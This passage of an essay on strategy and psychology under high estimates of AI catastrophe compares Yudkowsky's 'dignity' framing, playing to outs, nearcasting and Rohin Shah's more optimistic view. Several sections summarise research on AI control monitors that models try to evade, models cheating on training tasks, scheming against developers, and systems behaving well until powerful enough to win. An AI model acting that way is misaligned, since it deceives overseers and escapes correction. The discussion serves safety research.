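The same calculation can justify preparing for an unlikely future. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research organisation, separates the probability that AGI arrives at a given time from the difference a strategy would make if it did, which it calls leverage. Suppose a researcher could add one percentage point to the chance of survival if AGI arrives in five years, or four points if it arrives in twenty, but can prepare for only one. They should prepare for the later date unless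 they think the earlier one is more than 80 per cent likely, so they can choose the later date while still believing that AGI will probably arrive in five years.

### Does a planner get only one assumption?

Yudkowsky says that if there were a good argument for risking everything on an improbable assumption, a planner would get to make "exactly one of them, ever". The limit of one doesn't follow from the arithmetic. Suppose each assumption is independent of the others and 30 per cent likely, and the plan adds 20 percentage points to the chance of survival if they are all true.

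| Assumptions | Chance that all hold | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 6 points |
| 2 | 9% | 1.8 points |
| 3 | 2.7% | 0.54 points |
| 4 | 0.81% | 0.16 points |
| 5 | 0.24% | 0.049 points |

The limit depends on what else the planner could do. If their best ordinary project adds five points, a plan with one assumption beats it but a plan with two does not, so Yudkowsky's limit is right. If the ordinary project adds one point, a plan can make up to two assumptions and still beat it. If it adds only 0.05 points, like the modest project above, a plan can make up to four.

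This is a problem for Yudkowsky's advice, because the people he is addressing think that ordinary projects achieve almost nothing. By this reckoning, a pessimist's plan can rest on more assumptions than anyone else's and still be worth more than an ordinary project. But when the values are this small, a slight misjudgement can reverse the ranking. With four assumptions, the plan is worth about three times as much as the modest project if each assumption has a probability of 0.3, but less than the modest project if each probability is really 0.2 (0.2^4 × 20 points is 0.032 points).

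It is also unclear what counts as one assumption. "There will be a treaty" sounds like one, but it can include governments signing, companies obeying and the agreement lasting ten years. A planner could follow Yudkowsky's rule by describing everything they need as a single event. A better rule is to list every condition, estimate the chance that all of them hold, and check that the gain makes up for the risk that they don't. Each new assumption with a 30 per cent chance of holding has to more than triple the gain to be worth making.

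Yudkowsky's limit does work as a warning. Someone who has said "otherwise we're doomed" for a second time should stop and do the calculation.

### Playing to outs

Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepts most of Yudkowsky's strategy but describes it in terms borrowed from card games. An out is a draw that would still let a losing player win. In Magic: The Gathering, a good player who is far behind works out which draws could still win the game and sets up for them, even if they are unlikely, because limiting the damage each turn usually only delays the loss.

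Ladish doesn't recommend betting on a particular clever scheme. Real life is more complicated than Magic, and people may first have to find an out by looking for new alignment strategies, talented researchers or policies that buy time. In reply to a reader, Ladish admits not knowing of any outs and describes working on things an out would probably require.

That reply depends on the difference between comforting assumptions and things that have to go right in any future where people survive. Ladish expects any successful plan to need several such things, and thinks it is reasonable to work on one of them even if the others probably won't happen in time.

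Suppose survival requires a delay, a sound alignment method and companies willing to use it, with independent probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The chance of all three is 3 per cent. Raising the chance of a sound method from 0.3 to 0.4 raises the chance of all three to only 4 per cent, because neither the delay nor the companies' cooperation is likely. The comforting plan loses value in the same way, because it too depends on conditions that may not hold.

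If survival requires a delay, a planner loses nothing by ignoring worlds without one, because no project can help there. But if only the planner's favourite method requires the delay, other projects might help in those worlds. Applying Ladish's distinction therefore requires knowing that no other route exists, which is very hard to show. It is more realistic to check whether the same part appears in many different routes. A way of catching deceptive models, for example, would help under a treaty, in a race between companies, and in a world where AI systems do most of the alignment research.

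Several of Ladish's readers object that a card player knows which cards are in the deck, while people dealing with AI don't know their outs. What looks like an out may not be one, and people may be able to think of only a small share of the real ones. Someone who sacrifices everything for the outs they can see may destroy other outs without noticing. For example, a campaign of deception might win a short delay but leave governments unwilling to listen to the next warning.

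Another reader points out that a player may be wrong about how badly they are losing. If the next few turns might go better than expected, ordinary good play is usually better than a desperate gamble. The same applies to P(doom). Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that their pessimism is mistaken and that survival is fairly likely by default. A gamble that lowers the chance of survival by five percentage points in that case lowers it by one point overall. To make up for this, the gamble would have to raise the chance of survival by at least 1.25 points in the other 80 per cent of cases.

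Readers also worry that a hundred people playing to different outs would undermine one another's efforts, and that damaging plans are much easier to invent than successful ones. Ladish replies that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, citing Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The example isn't very reassuring, since the attack killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands. Ladish also thinks that having too few good plans is a bigger problem than having too many dangerous ones. That may be true of how most people respond, but a few dangerous plans could still do most of the harm.

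### Waiting for a cleverer generation

*FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, which tsvibt published in August 2026, explicitly relies on outs. It defends work on reprogenetics, the use of genetic technology to influence which genes parents pass on to their children. The hope is that reprogenetics would produce many exceptionally intelligent people, who could then solve alignment or find another way to avoid catastrophe.

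A reader of *New cause area*, a related post on amplifying human intelligence, objects that an enhanced child born today would need at least 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher. tsvibt concedes that reprogenetics is almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years.

The plan therefore works only if AGI takes a long time, but tsvibt doesn't assume that it will and instead adds up the plan's value over the possible arrival dates. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that AGI arrives, if it hasn't already. The chance that it still hasn't arrived is 12.9 per cent after 40 years (0.95^40) and 7.7 per cent after 50. If enhanced people would rescue the world in year 50, bringing the rescue forward to year 40 saves the worlds in which AGI would have arrived in between, which reduces the total risk by about five percentage points.

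If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, it is about 79 per cent likely to arrive within 15 years, a timeline tsvibt calls extremely aggressive. Even on this timeline, the same ten-year gain reduces the risk by about one percentage point (0.9^40 − 0.9^50).

These figures are generous because they depend on AGI always causing extinction if it arrives before the rescue, on the rescue always working, and on someone being able to bring the technology forward by a decade. If smarter people would have only a one in four chance of finding a solution, the reductions fall to about 1.3 and 0.24 points. With the same chance of success, a funder who brings the technology forward by one year, from year 50 to year 49, reduces the risk by about 0.1 points in the slower case and 0.014 in the faster one.

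The constant yearly chance also matters, because it always leaves some probability that AGI is more than 40 years away. Someone who puts that probability at 0.2 per cent can get at most 0.2 percentage points from the whole ten-year gain. tsvibt also acknowledges that the FAQ collects arguments in one direction and leaves out ways more intelligent people could increase the risk, for instance by choosing to make AI more powerful. A full comparison would have to subtract that added risk.

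tsvibt's other main argument is that the work is neglected. The third person to work on speeding up intelligence amplification may achieve more than the three-thousandth to work on AI safety. This fits the comparison above, since the value of joining a project depends on what one more person would change. It is a better reason to pay for a small programme than to move most of the field into it.

Whether reprogenetics is necessary depends on how hard alignment is. tsvibt compares solving alignment soon to asking the ancient Greeks to reach the moon in 15 years, and concludes that quick alignment research isn't a feasible way out. Readers who agree will see few alternatives to making people smarter, while those who think alignment is merely difficult will see reprogenetics as one slow option among many. tsvibt states when the plan fails and counts those worlds, so the plan isn't a comforting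 assumption in either case.

A pause in AI development would help, and *New cause area* calls one the top priority but says people will still need a way out in the long run. In the FAQ, tsvibt compares a pause without further progress to bailing water out of a boat without patching the hull. If there is only one long-term solution, finishing it a year sooner is as valuable as extending the pause by a year, because either removes one year of exposure. Increasing the intelligence of adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. tsvibt would probably switch to a very large, well-funded effort to do this, but doubts that a smaller one would be faster, since nobody has a method likely to work and each experiment could take months or years.

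### Research for a world that AI has transformed

Anthropic's 2025 *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* also began by narrowing the range of futures it considered. Anthropic wrote that its research matters in worlds with a substantial risk of AI catastrophe, and that AI will have radically transformed those worlds by the time the risk arises. Its researchers then looked for technical work that people could do now.

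When comparing safety projects, it is reasonable to ignore worlds where AI is safe, because no project can remove a risk that isn't there. The researcher with the imaginary treaty instead selected worlds by how easy it was to help, not by whether help was needed. The other half of Anthropic's claim is a forecast, and it could be wrong if AI becomes dangerous before it has changed much else.

One of the recommended directions is AI control, surrounding a system with safeguards strong enough that it couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Control doesn't require alignment to have succeeded. But Anthropic says it is appropriate only while systems are powerful enough to be dangerous without safeguards and too weak to get around them, and only a careful developer would set it up properly. If AI systems pass through that range in two years, control provides some protection during that period,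 but its lasting value depends on what people do with the time.

Researchers can test some of these conditions now. They can ask a model to slip insecure code past a monitor and see how often it succeeds. Other monitors read a model's internal activity instead of its answers, and developers may have to train them on artificial examples of misbehaviour because they have no real ones. Anthropic says developers would then need to check that these monitors also work on dangerous outputs a model produces itself.

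Anthropic also wants better ways to train systems on tasks where their human supervisors make systematic mistakes. A clever student with a less clever teacher might learn to write answers they know are wrong because those answers earn high marks. Anthropic suggests studying this today with test cases whose answers researchers can reliably judge. As with the weak-to-strong experiments, the results carry over only if human supervisors make mistakes similar to those in the test cases.

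These projects still rely on the future turning out a certain way. But they are much better grounded than the imaginary treaty because a researcher can name each condition, test part of it on existing systems, and drop the project if the test goes badly.

### Planning for a world like today's

Karnofsky has suggested a method he calls nearcasting as a different way to handle uncertainty about the future. He was finding it hard to recommend actions because many that would help if AI develops one way would do harm if it develops another way. Nearcasting means working out what people should do if the key events happen in a world much like today's. The name comes from nowcasting. An example of nowcasting is estimating who would win an election held today, which is easier than predicting the result months ahead.

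His main example is an invented company called Magma. Its leaders have good reason to believe they can build AI within about a year that would greatly speed up science and technology. They train their systems on many different tasks, with people approving or disapproving of the results. They can delay each release by 6 to 24 months for safety without a less careful competitor releasing a similar system first. Most other things are the same as today, including how little anyone can see of a model's reasoning.

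This gives a planner a company, a training method and limited time, so they can ask which tests Magma should run before release and who could prepare them. Karnofsky also thinks that if powerful AI arrives soon, it will probably do so in a world like this, with little time left to think. People can repeat the exercise every few years and see how their conclusions change. He calls this a poor feedback loop, but one of the few available in AI strategy.

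Nearcasting also assumes a particular future, but unlike the imaginary treaty, Karnofsky's scenario is chosen because it is easy to picture and highly important, not because it makes his plans succeed. It does help his plans by letting Magma delay for up to two years. A planner should also run the exercise with a competitor one month behind, because a year-long safety test that is useful in Karnofsky's version would take too long in that one.

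Karnofsky's nearcast assumes that powerful AI is a year away and the world has barely changed. He acknowledges that this implies an extremely fast transition, and he expects the real one to be more gradual. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* describes two paths that need different preparation. On one, AI speeds up AI research before much else changes, so AGI arrives in a world like ours, and preparing to automate safety research is especially important. On the other, AI transforms the economy first, so by the time AGI is possible, AI is a much bigger political issue and governments may be struggling to keep up. A nearcast suits the first path well but could mislead someone preparing for the second. Karnofsky suggests starting with the nearcast and then asking how reality might differ, which only works if the planner does the second step.

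He later used nearcasting to challenge the idea that only a miracle can save humanity. He imagines a future in which the groups worried about AI risk barely grow and make no surprising discoveries, and he still puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10 per cent. He calls this "success without dignity". In his story, AI systems of roughly human ability are fairly easy to align. Companies use basic precautions, such as training some AI systems to point out dangers in others. Safe systems soon far outnumber dangerous ones and help with alignment research, computer security and enforcing safety standards.

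Karnofsky grants that many people will find this vague and wishful. AI might surpass human ability too quickly, it might have dangerous ambitions once it reaches human-level ability, or a few bad systems might do more damage than many good ones can prevent. He considers each of these less than 50 per cent likely. Even if each had a 49 per cent chance and they were independent, there would still be about a 13 per cent chance of avoiding all three. That is consistent with his figure but leaves little room for anything else to go wrong.

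One part of the story already looks less promising. Karnofsky was encouraged that developers trained the best models of the time mostly to predict human writing, with very little reward for achieving results by whatever means worked. He guessed that this would change, and tsvibt's FAQ lists large-scale training on tasks with checkable answers among the causes of recent progress. Such training doesn't make a takeover certain.

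Karnofsky's argument still matters for planning because it gives a reason to reject the premise that nothing helps unless a special assumption comes true. If survival is possible in an ordinary, badly managed future, then better monitoring, security and public communication can all raise the odds of survival. He suspects that some people prefer to believe only a brilliant insight can help because they would rather look for one than deal with regulators and public relations. People who like working with institutions could just as easily be suspected of believing what suits them, and neither suspicion is evidence about how hard alignment is.

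### One unreasonably specific story

A LessWrong writer who works on AI evaluations suggests a simpler check, which is whether people can tell at least one "unreasonably specific" story of how today's work leads to the outcome they want. The story almost certainly won't come true in detail, because each added detail makes it less likely. But if someone can't imagine even one way for their work to help, they probably have the wrong plan.

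Suppose someone designs tests of whether a model could help people make biological weapons. In the story, they work at a leading AI company because it trusts its own staff more than outsiders. Their test finds a serious danger, and the company delays the release or adds safeguards. Writing the story out makes it clear that the plan depends on managers acting on a bad result. An employee who doubts they would can look for evidence, such as what the company did last time, or take the work elsewhere.

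The story doesn't have to be probable. If it has five steps, each 50 per cent likely given the ones before it, it has about a 3 per cent chance of coming true. But the test might also help in other ways, such as by informing a regulator or warning a competitor. If there are ten such stories, each with a 3 per cent chance, and no two can happen together, the test has a 30 per cent chance of helping. The treaty researcher's work might depend on a single story, which would leave it with a 3 per cent chance.

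A single story can't show that difference, or that the work is the best use of anyone's time. The LessWrong writer gives the example of talking to friends and family about extinction risk. The story is sound, because public concern influences politicians, who could support an international agreement. But contacting a representative or reaching a larger audience might do more. A story can also be fake backchaining if someone invents it to justify work they had already chosen.

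A planner can make the check more demanding by writing a second story in which the least likely step fails. The evaluator can suppose that managers ignore the result, and then ask whether a regulator would see it and have the power to act. The treaty researcher has to suppose there is no treaty. Without one, their tools arrive ten years after the dangerous systems, so they would have to find something useful that a half-finished tool could do within five years.

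## How expecting failure can stop people from acting

Suppose the treaty researcher does find a use for a half-finished tool. They have the skills, a company will let them try it, and they could start on Monday. They may still not start, because they expect humanity to lose no matter what they do. This is motivational paralysis, which differs from planning paralysis because the researcher can name a next step and may even agree that it is the best one.

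### How effort stops

Paralysis often begins when people work backward from the disaster and find an obstacle on every route. In his 2022 essay, Yudkowsky follows one such route, starting from Chris Olah's research on the internal workings of neural networks. At best, he writes, this research would let somebody at an AI company warn that a new system might be planning to deceive its operators. Nobody would know what to tell the managers to do, because detecting such a plan doesn't show how to build a system without one. The managers would carry on, since the warning might be mistaken and competitors would be close behind. Even if two leading companies stopped, he expects a third to destroy the world about a year later.

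If someone believes humanity's chance of survival is close to zero, and they are one researcher among many, their own contribution to that chance seems to be nothing. As Yudkowsky puts it, doubling humanity's chances "will only take them from 0% to 0%".

People who expect an AI catastrophe may stop trying to prevent it. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a LessWrong summary of that essay, describes one person who lies in bed all day, depressed, and another who gives up alignment research and spends a tech company salary on short-term pleasures.

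In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025), the LessWrong writer Ruby suspects that depression often starts when people feel stuck. Ruby guesses that the brain sees no way to an acceptable outcome, so it withdraws motivation from whatever the person is doing. That could be useful if the person then switched to a better plan, but it would only do damage if every plan looked equally hopeless.

An all-or-nothing goal makes the problem worse. A doctor who can't cure a patient can still relieve their pain and consider that worthwhile. But if a researcher's only measure of success is that AI never causes a catastrophe, a better test or a delayed release doesn't count as progress.

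Ruby recalls Yudkowsky once claiming that most people, unlike him, cannot work hard on a plan they feel has less than a 70 per cent chance of success. Ruby isn't sure where Yudkowsky said it, and the figure doesn't come from a measurement. If it is even roughly right, the problem affects many people besides extreme pessimists, since someone who gives humanity a 50 per cent chance would also struggle to work hard toward survival itself.

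### Small chances and large stakes

An action's value depends on how much it changes the chance of survival, so it can be worth taking even when that chance is low. If a project raises the chance from 3 to 3.1 per cent, it saves about eight million lives in expectation, given a world population of about eight billion. A project that adds one chance in a million still saves about 8,000.

The paralysed researcher focuses on the 3 per cent and ignores the tenth of a point. Ruby compares this to losing $999,000 of a million dollars in a fire and then burning the last thousand, which nobody would do.

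The comparison is a good reason not to treat a small gain as no gain, but it doesn't help anyone choose between small gains. Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million change, and when the stakes are this large, almost any far-fetched scheme looks worthwhile. The change could also be for the worse, and large stakes don't help a planner decide whether to pursue a project if they can't tell whether it is more likely to help or to harm.

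Doing less can also be a reasonable choice. Ruby divides the value people pursue into harvesting, which is enjoying things now, and sowing, which is preparing for later. He thinks likely doom shifts the balance toward harvesting, particularly if nobody can do anything about it. A researcher who cuts their hours to spend time with their children may have chosen this deliberately, while the one lying in bed gets neither research done nor time with their children.

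### Log odds as a score

Yudkowsky proposes a different goal. Instead of aiming for survival, people should aim to improve humanity's log odds of survival, which he calls dignity. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

log odds = log₂(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability of survival. With logarithms to base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one bit to the log odds. At 1 per cent, the odds are 1 to 99 and the log odds are about −6.6. A project that doubles the odds to 2 to 99 raises the log odds to about −5.6 and the probability to 1.98 per cent.

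| Chance before | Chance after doubling the odds | Gain in survival | Gain in dignity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 points | 1 bit |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 points | 1 bit |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 points | 1 bit |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 points | 1 bit |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 points | 1 bit |

Dignity points give a pessimist a score they can be fairly confident of improving, even when they can't be confident that humanity will survive. Ruby thinks this may be the main advantage of dignity, since someone might have a better than 70 per cent chance of earning a point even if humanity's chances are tiny. Each point represents a doubling of the odds of survival, so seven points would raise the chance from 1 per cent to about 56 per cent. Yudkowsky tells readers not to count on that, because he expects only a handful of projects to contribute anything and plenty of bad news in the meantime.

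The score works only if the chance of survival is above zero. A probability of exactly zero has log odds of minus infinity, and doubling it leaves it at zero, so Yudkowsky's "0%" must mean a small probability that rounds to zero.

A planner who knows what each project would do, and compares them all from the same starting probability, will rank them the same way by log odds as by chance of survival. The rankings can differ when the starting probability is uncertain. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard, with a 1 per cent chance of survival, or easy, with a 50 per cent chance. One project helps only if alignment is hard, in which case it doubles the odds of survival. Another helps only if alignment is easy, in which case it raises the chance of survival from 50 to 60 per cent.

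The project for the hard case adds one bit half the time, an average of 0.5 bits. The project for the easy case adds 0.58 bits half the time, an average of 0.29. The hard-case project therefore earns more dignity, but it raises the overall chance of survival by only about half a percentage point, while the easy-case project raises it by five. The planner can avoid this mistake by calculating the overall chance of survival under each project before converting to log odds.

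Averaging log odds also penalises some good gambles. Suppose the chance of survival is 1 per cent, and a project has a one in ten chance of raising it to 20 per cent but otherwise lowers it to 0.5 per cent. The project raises the overall chance to 2.45 per cent, yet it lowers the average log odds from −6.6 to about −7.1.

In explaining how hard he has worked, Yudkowsky appeals to the chance of survival as well as to dignity. He says he fought hardest when humanity's chances seemed to be around 50 per cent, and burned himself out "to some degree". He had chosen to do this and didn't regret it. By 2022 he was taking some time off and trying a little less hard, because he thought effort matters most in the middle of the curve, where the same improvement in log odds raises the chance of survival most. In the table, doubling the odds from a 50 per cent chance adds about 17 times as much to the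 chance of survival as doubling them from a 1 per cent chance.

Measured by dignity alone, a bit earned in 2022 was worth as much as a bit earned in the hopeful years, so he would have had no reason to ease off. He seems to use log odds to keep going and the chance of survival to decide how hard to push. This division is sensible, but it depends on judging the odds correctly at the time. Someone who wrongly thinks the chance of survival has fallen to 1 per cent will slow down just when their work matters most.

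His burnout is sometimes easy to misread as a result of despair. By his own account, he overworked while he was relatively hopeful.

### Changing one's psychology, beliefs or goals

*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* presents Yudkowsky's proposal as one of three ways to escape the paralysis. People can change their psychology so that poor odds no longer stop them, come to believe that something they do will make survival likely, or change their goal to one they can reach.

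Changing one's psychology would be ideal, since it leaves both the beliefs and the goal intact, but the summary's writer thinks the historical record shows that it is very hard. Johannes Mayer, another LessWrong writer, says he managed it at least for a day. He felt at peace while thinking about doom and still intended to work against it, without pushing the thought away or redefining success. He credits meditation, but admits he hasn't really explained how he did it and might feel different soon.

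Mayer points out that many people enjoy video games in which they can only survive longer, never win. He concedes that players can see how long they have lasted, while people working on AI risk rarely see progress so clearly. In another game, he was losing so badly that all he could still build was boxes of dirt. He kept playing, his opponent grew careless, and he won. The story is encouraging, but people are less likely to write about games they dragged out and lost.

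According to the summary, the popular choice is to change one's beliefs, which people call hope. This is risky because beliefs depend on one another. Someone who convinces themselves that their project will probably work may also have to believe that AI progress is slow or that companies are careful, and will then make bad decisions about other things. If they already had good evidence for the hopeful belief, they would only be correcting a mistake.

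Changing one's goal is also risky, because the best action for the new goal may not be the best for the old one. The summary's writer thinks aiming for dignity distorts people's choices less than false hope does, and compares people who do so to soldiers in a hopeless battle who resolve to fight to the death instead of telling themselves that a miracle will save them.

The summary gives the new goal as "my actions increase the log-odds that humanity survives this century". Someone who focuses on what *their* actions achieve might keep a job that a colleague would do better. The word "dignity" can also tempt people to do things that look good but don't improve the odds of survival. Yudkowsky writes that humanity's tombstone will look better if somebody warned the managers and they had reasonable-sounding grounds for going ahead. But if the managers were certain to go ahead, the warning did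 not improve the odds.

A reader of *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* defends the word "dignity", arguing that people may see no chance of survival in either of two plans and yet sense that one is more dignified. If that sense picks up differences that their survival estimates miss, it can help them choose. But dignity is then a proxy for the chance of survival, and nobody has checked that it goes up when humanity's chances do.

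In *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them* (2025), Ruby quotes the writer TurnTrout, who imagines a mother trapped in a vault and argues that someone looking for a way to get her out will search differently from someone looking for a dignified plan. Ruby replies that this is true only of people who are bad at making dignified plans. When his wife had cancer, he did many things so that, if she died, he wouldn't later think of something else he could have tried. She recovered. Wanting to avoid regret and wanting to save her led him to do much the same things, perhaps because he could find out which treatments worked.

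### What the April Fool's post meant

Yudkowsky published his essay "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on 1 April 2022. Near the end, an imaginary reader asks whether it is an April Fool's joke, and he answers that of course it is. Many readers weren't sure how much of the essay to believe.

A MIRI employee later explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares read and endorsed, that only the title and that reassuring answer were jokes. The employee said the rest honestly described Yudkowsky's outlook and a way of thinking he had found fairly motivating, though readers shouldn't take "0%" literally. Yudkowsky was suggesting that others who shared his pessimism adopt the same approach, partly to avoid deceiving themselves.

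MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and it did not require its researchers to think in terms of dignity. They did not all share Yudkowsky's pessimism either. About a year earlier, five of them had answered a survey question about the risk from AI, giving 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 per cent. Three of the five therefore saw at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the bad outcome, although five replies may not represent the whole team.

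The employee also mentioned a 2014 newspaper article that paraphrased Soares as giving only a 5 per cent chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. He went on to run MIRI, and his estimate later rose above 10 per cent for a while before falling again. So expecting failure doesn't stop everyone. But an organisation like MIRI tends to keep the people who can work at such odds and lose those who can't, so we can't tell from its staff how common that ability is.

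Another reader complained that the essay didn't make clear what Yudkowsky wanted researchers to do, if most approaches to alignment would fail and he wasn't telling them either to quit or to join MIRI. The employee suggested looking for ways to make AI systems easier to understand, trying new approaches to alignment, recruiting people such as physicists who might think differently, and building teams able to run large experiments if a good idea appeared. Discouraged researchers may need specific suggestions like these as much as a new way to measure success.

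### Whether the framing helps

Ladish finds the phrase "dying with dignity" depressing. When he searched for it online, the first results were about terminally ill people who choose to end their lives. For him, the word "dying" outweighs any comfort in "dignity". He prefers "playing to outs" because it lets him hope to win while admitting that he probably won't.

In the comments on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish says a leading alignment researcher told him that Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan will fail had hurt their motivation. This is a second-hand report about one unnamed person, and Ladish says he doesn't know how large the effect is. The complaint is also about years of criticism, not the word "dignity". Still, the report suggests that Yudkowsky's pessimism could cause some of the paralysis his essay is meant to relieve.

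Another reader said this might happen because, whatever Yudkowsky intends, people may conclude that they should keep quiet even if they think they have a solution, since they aren't him and can't reason properly about the subject. That would discourage the independent attempts that he and Soares say the field needs.

Yudkowsky's essay made other readers more motivated to act. One wrote that the essay, together with a report on alignment strategies that don't work, had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment, because they realised they couldn't leave it to the experts. Another said that the prospect of dying soon, along with their family and friends, made them more inclined to look for ways to prevent it. But a third told Yudkowsky that aiming for dignity felt like giving up, and that they would never fight as hard for it as for a future they wanted to live in.

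These comments come from people who chose to write them, most within days of reading the essay. They can't show whether it encouraged more people than it discouraged, or whether those who resolved to act did so. But they make it unlikely that one framing suits everyone. Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague, advised people to try several and keep whichever works for them. He thought the angry readers risked losing sight of reality and the dignified ones risked losing motivation.

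### Accepting the feelings

Ruby wrote *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* (2022) after two weeks in which Yudkowsky published his essay and several AI laboratories released impressive new results. He mainly advised readers not to panic. He told them to form their own view of the risk, find a way to live with it that kept them in touch with reality, be gentle with themselves, and avoid rash action. He said they might have to wait before they could contribute anything, and he thought that was fine.

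He also warned them about the unilateralist's curse. When many people could each take a drastic step alone, the person who takes it is likely to be the one who most overestimates its benefits. Even if 99 out of 100 people correctly see that a political stunt would backfire, the remaining person can still carry it out.

One reader of the guide showed how hard the first piece of advice is to follow. They had read about alignment for years but couldn't judge the technical arguments, and gathered from the site that they ought to quit their job and borrow money for a degree in machine learning. Ruby replied that the apparent majority view on a website was not enough evidence to justify taking out loans. Others pointed out that grants were available and that plenty of useful jobs didn't require the degree. A second reader said that good bloggers could probably make them just as alarmed about climate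 change or hyperinflation, so they had learned not to trust that feeling.

By 2025, Ruby thought his advice was sound but not enough to deal with expecting to lose everything he valued. He had become a father and didn't know whether his daughter would reach adolescence. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* therefore focuses more on feelings and borrows from acceptance and commitment therapy, in which people learn to make room for painful emotions while acting on what they value.

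Ruby accepts feeling dread but still wants to change the situation that causes it. Someone can feel dread and still enjoy a meal with their family that evening. If they treat the dread as unbearable, they may grab whatever relieves it fastest, such as a comforting belief, a constant distraction or a desperate plan. He says the two honest ways to feel better are to improve the situation and to make one's beliefs more accurate. Once people have made room for their feelings, he says, they should pursue whatever value is still available.

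Spencer Greenberg gives similar advice in a 2026 interview summarised by Luisa Rodriguez. He distinguishes acceptance from resignation with the example of a patient who is probably dying, accepts the odds and still does everything possible to improve them. He also thinks working as hard as possible is a naive way to get the most done.

Ruby thinks predicting doom can make people depressed, and that depression makes all their predictions gloomier. In an invented example, suppose some bad news should raise a person's P(doom) by ten percentage points, but each extra point lowers their mood enough to add another half a point. The estimate would rise by 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, approaching a total increase of 20 points, half of it due to mood. Such an effect would mean that despair among pessimists is partly a cause of their pessimism, though nobody in this discussion has measured it.

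Ruby notices two other pressures toward believing that doom is certain. Uncertainty is unpleasant, so becoming certain of doom can be a relief. Someone who has already given up hope also has less to lose from further bad news. Ruby tries to resist both pressures. He told one reader he would put the risk at perhaps 90 to 95 per cent, and he doesn't think he knows enough to rule out survival.

Before acting on a high P(doom), a depressed researcher can check whether their estimate rose because they learned something or because their mood worsened. Comparing it with an earlier estimate, written down with reasons, would help. An unusually cheerful researcher can make the same check if their estimate has fallen.

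Some people doubt that Ruby should focus on the danger as steadily as he does. He calls himself a "Looker" and accepts that he probably looks too much. One reader said that putting so much mental energy into doom sounded like obsessive-compulsive disorder, and recommended practising the thought that P(doom) is close to zero for a few minutes at a time. Sarah, a writer whose essay Ruby discusses in *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them*, works as if only a few years are left but tries to live as if there is plenty of time. She admits that this is a form of denial. Ruby doesn't object to people putting the fear aside for an afternoon, as long as they don't try to avoid it altogether. That seems a reasonable compromise, since a researcher can work on extinction risk without thinking about it in the evenings.

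### Doubting that failure is nearly certain

People would need none of these techniques if they had no good reason to expect failure. Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, thinks catastrophic misalignment probably won't happen. In an 80,000 Hours interview published in June 2026, he says he has never seen a compelling argument that it happens by default. He still finds it plausible enough to work on preventing it.

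Shah agrees that companies could easily, by accident, train AI systems to deceive people. But he expects training tasks to last a week or a month at most, so the natural prediction is a system that cheats to score well over that period. Taking over the world would serve much longer-term goals. He knows of no argument that rules out deception learned on short tasks developing into such goals, but he doesn't expect it. He also looked into reports of models scheming against their developers. Some models seemed to be playing the part of an evil AI from science fiction, while others were protecting a value that the developers might well have wanted, such as refusing to help with something harmful.

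He also thinks researchers will meet many of the problems early enough to work on them. He concedes that a system might behave well until it was powerful enough to win, so safety methods would have to keep working past that point. Unlike many optimists, he takes little comfort from how well today's models behave, because his original worry was about supervising systems whose reasoning people can't follow, and he didn't think such systems existed yet.

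Shah stresses that he speaks for himself, but he works for a company that builds these systems. He also recorded the interview before Anthropic released the third version of its safety policy in February 2026, and later evidence could change these conclusions. He declined to answer Yudkowsky's case in detail because he finds that arguing against one part leads to another. He accepts the case as a reason to think misaligned goals are plausible, but doesn't see how it shows they are extremely likely.

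Shah's view should affect a pessimist's estimate even if they think he is probably wrong. Suppose they think there is a four in five chance that Yudkowsky is right and survival is 1 per cent likely, and a one in five chance that someone like Shah is right and it is 90 per cent likely. Their overall estimate should be about 19 per cent. To stay near zero, they would have to be almost sure that Shah is wrong. They would also have to dismiss other informed people, such as Karnofsky, who put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10 per cent even without unusual wisdom or luck. In 2022, a reader of *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* described Yudkowsky as a pessimistic outlier even among alignment researchers close to his own community.

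Shah's description of his job also bears on Yudkowsky's story about the ignored warning. His team has no veto at Google DeepMind. If he thinks a model is unsafe, he tells his manager, who can recommend against releasing it, but the chief executive can overrule them both. He says companies can make only a few safety improvements at a time, because any change to a model can upset many other things it has to do well. But he also says that Google DeepMind won't release a model that does badly enough on its tests for present-day harms, and that it can change the filters around a model more easily than the model itself. Warnings can therefore reach the people who decide, but they are more likely to get through if they come with a specific fix that won't damage the product, and researchers can work on finding such fixes.

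Shah doesn't require a complete solution before starting. The LessWrong post *rohin shah on agi safety* quotes him as saying that the goal isn't "Know how to align ASI, or else do nothing", where ASI means artificial superintelligence. His team usually plans between three months and five years ahead. He would also ask whether each step in building larger models is safe, and he thinks evidence that a step was unsafe would do more than anything else to win support for a pause. A researcher can reach or miss such goals within a few years, so they offer much of what Yudkowsky wanted from dignity without assuming that humanity will probably lose. They help less with a problem that needs ten years of preparation but shows no sign until the tenth year.

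## What surveys show about burnout and despair

Ruby, Ladish and their readers describe what expecting doom did to them or to people they know. Surveys can show how common distress is among people who do this kind of work, and whether it usually takes the form of despair. The few existing surveys are small, and none reports how its respondents plan.

### More overwork than hopelessness

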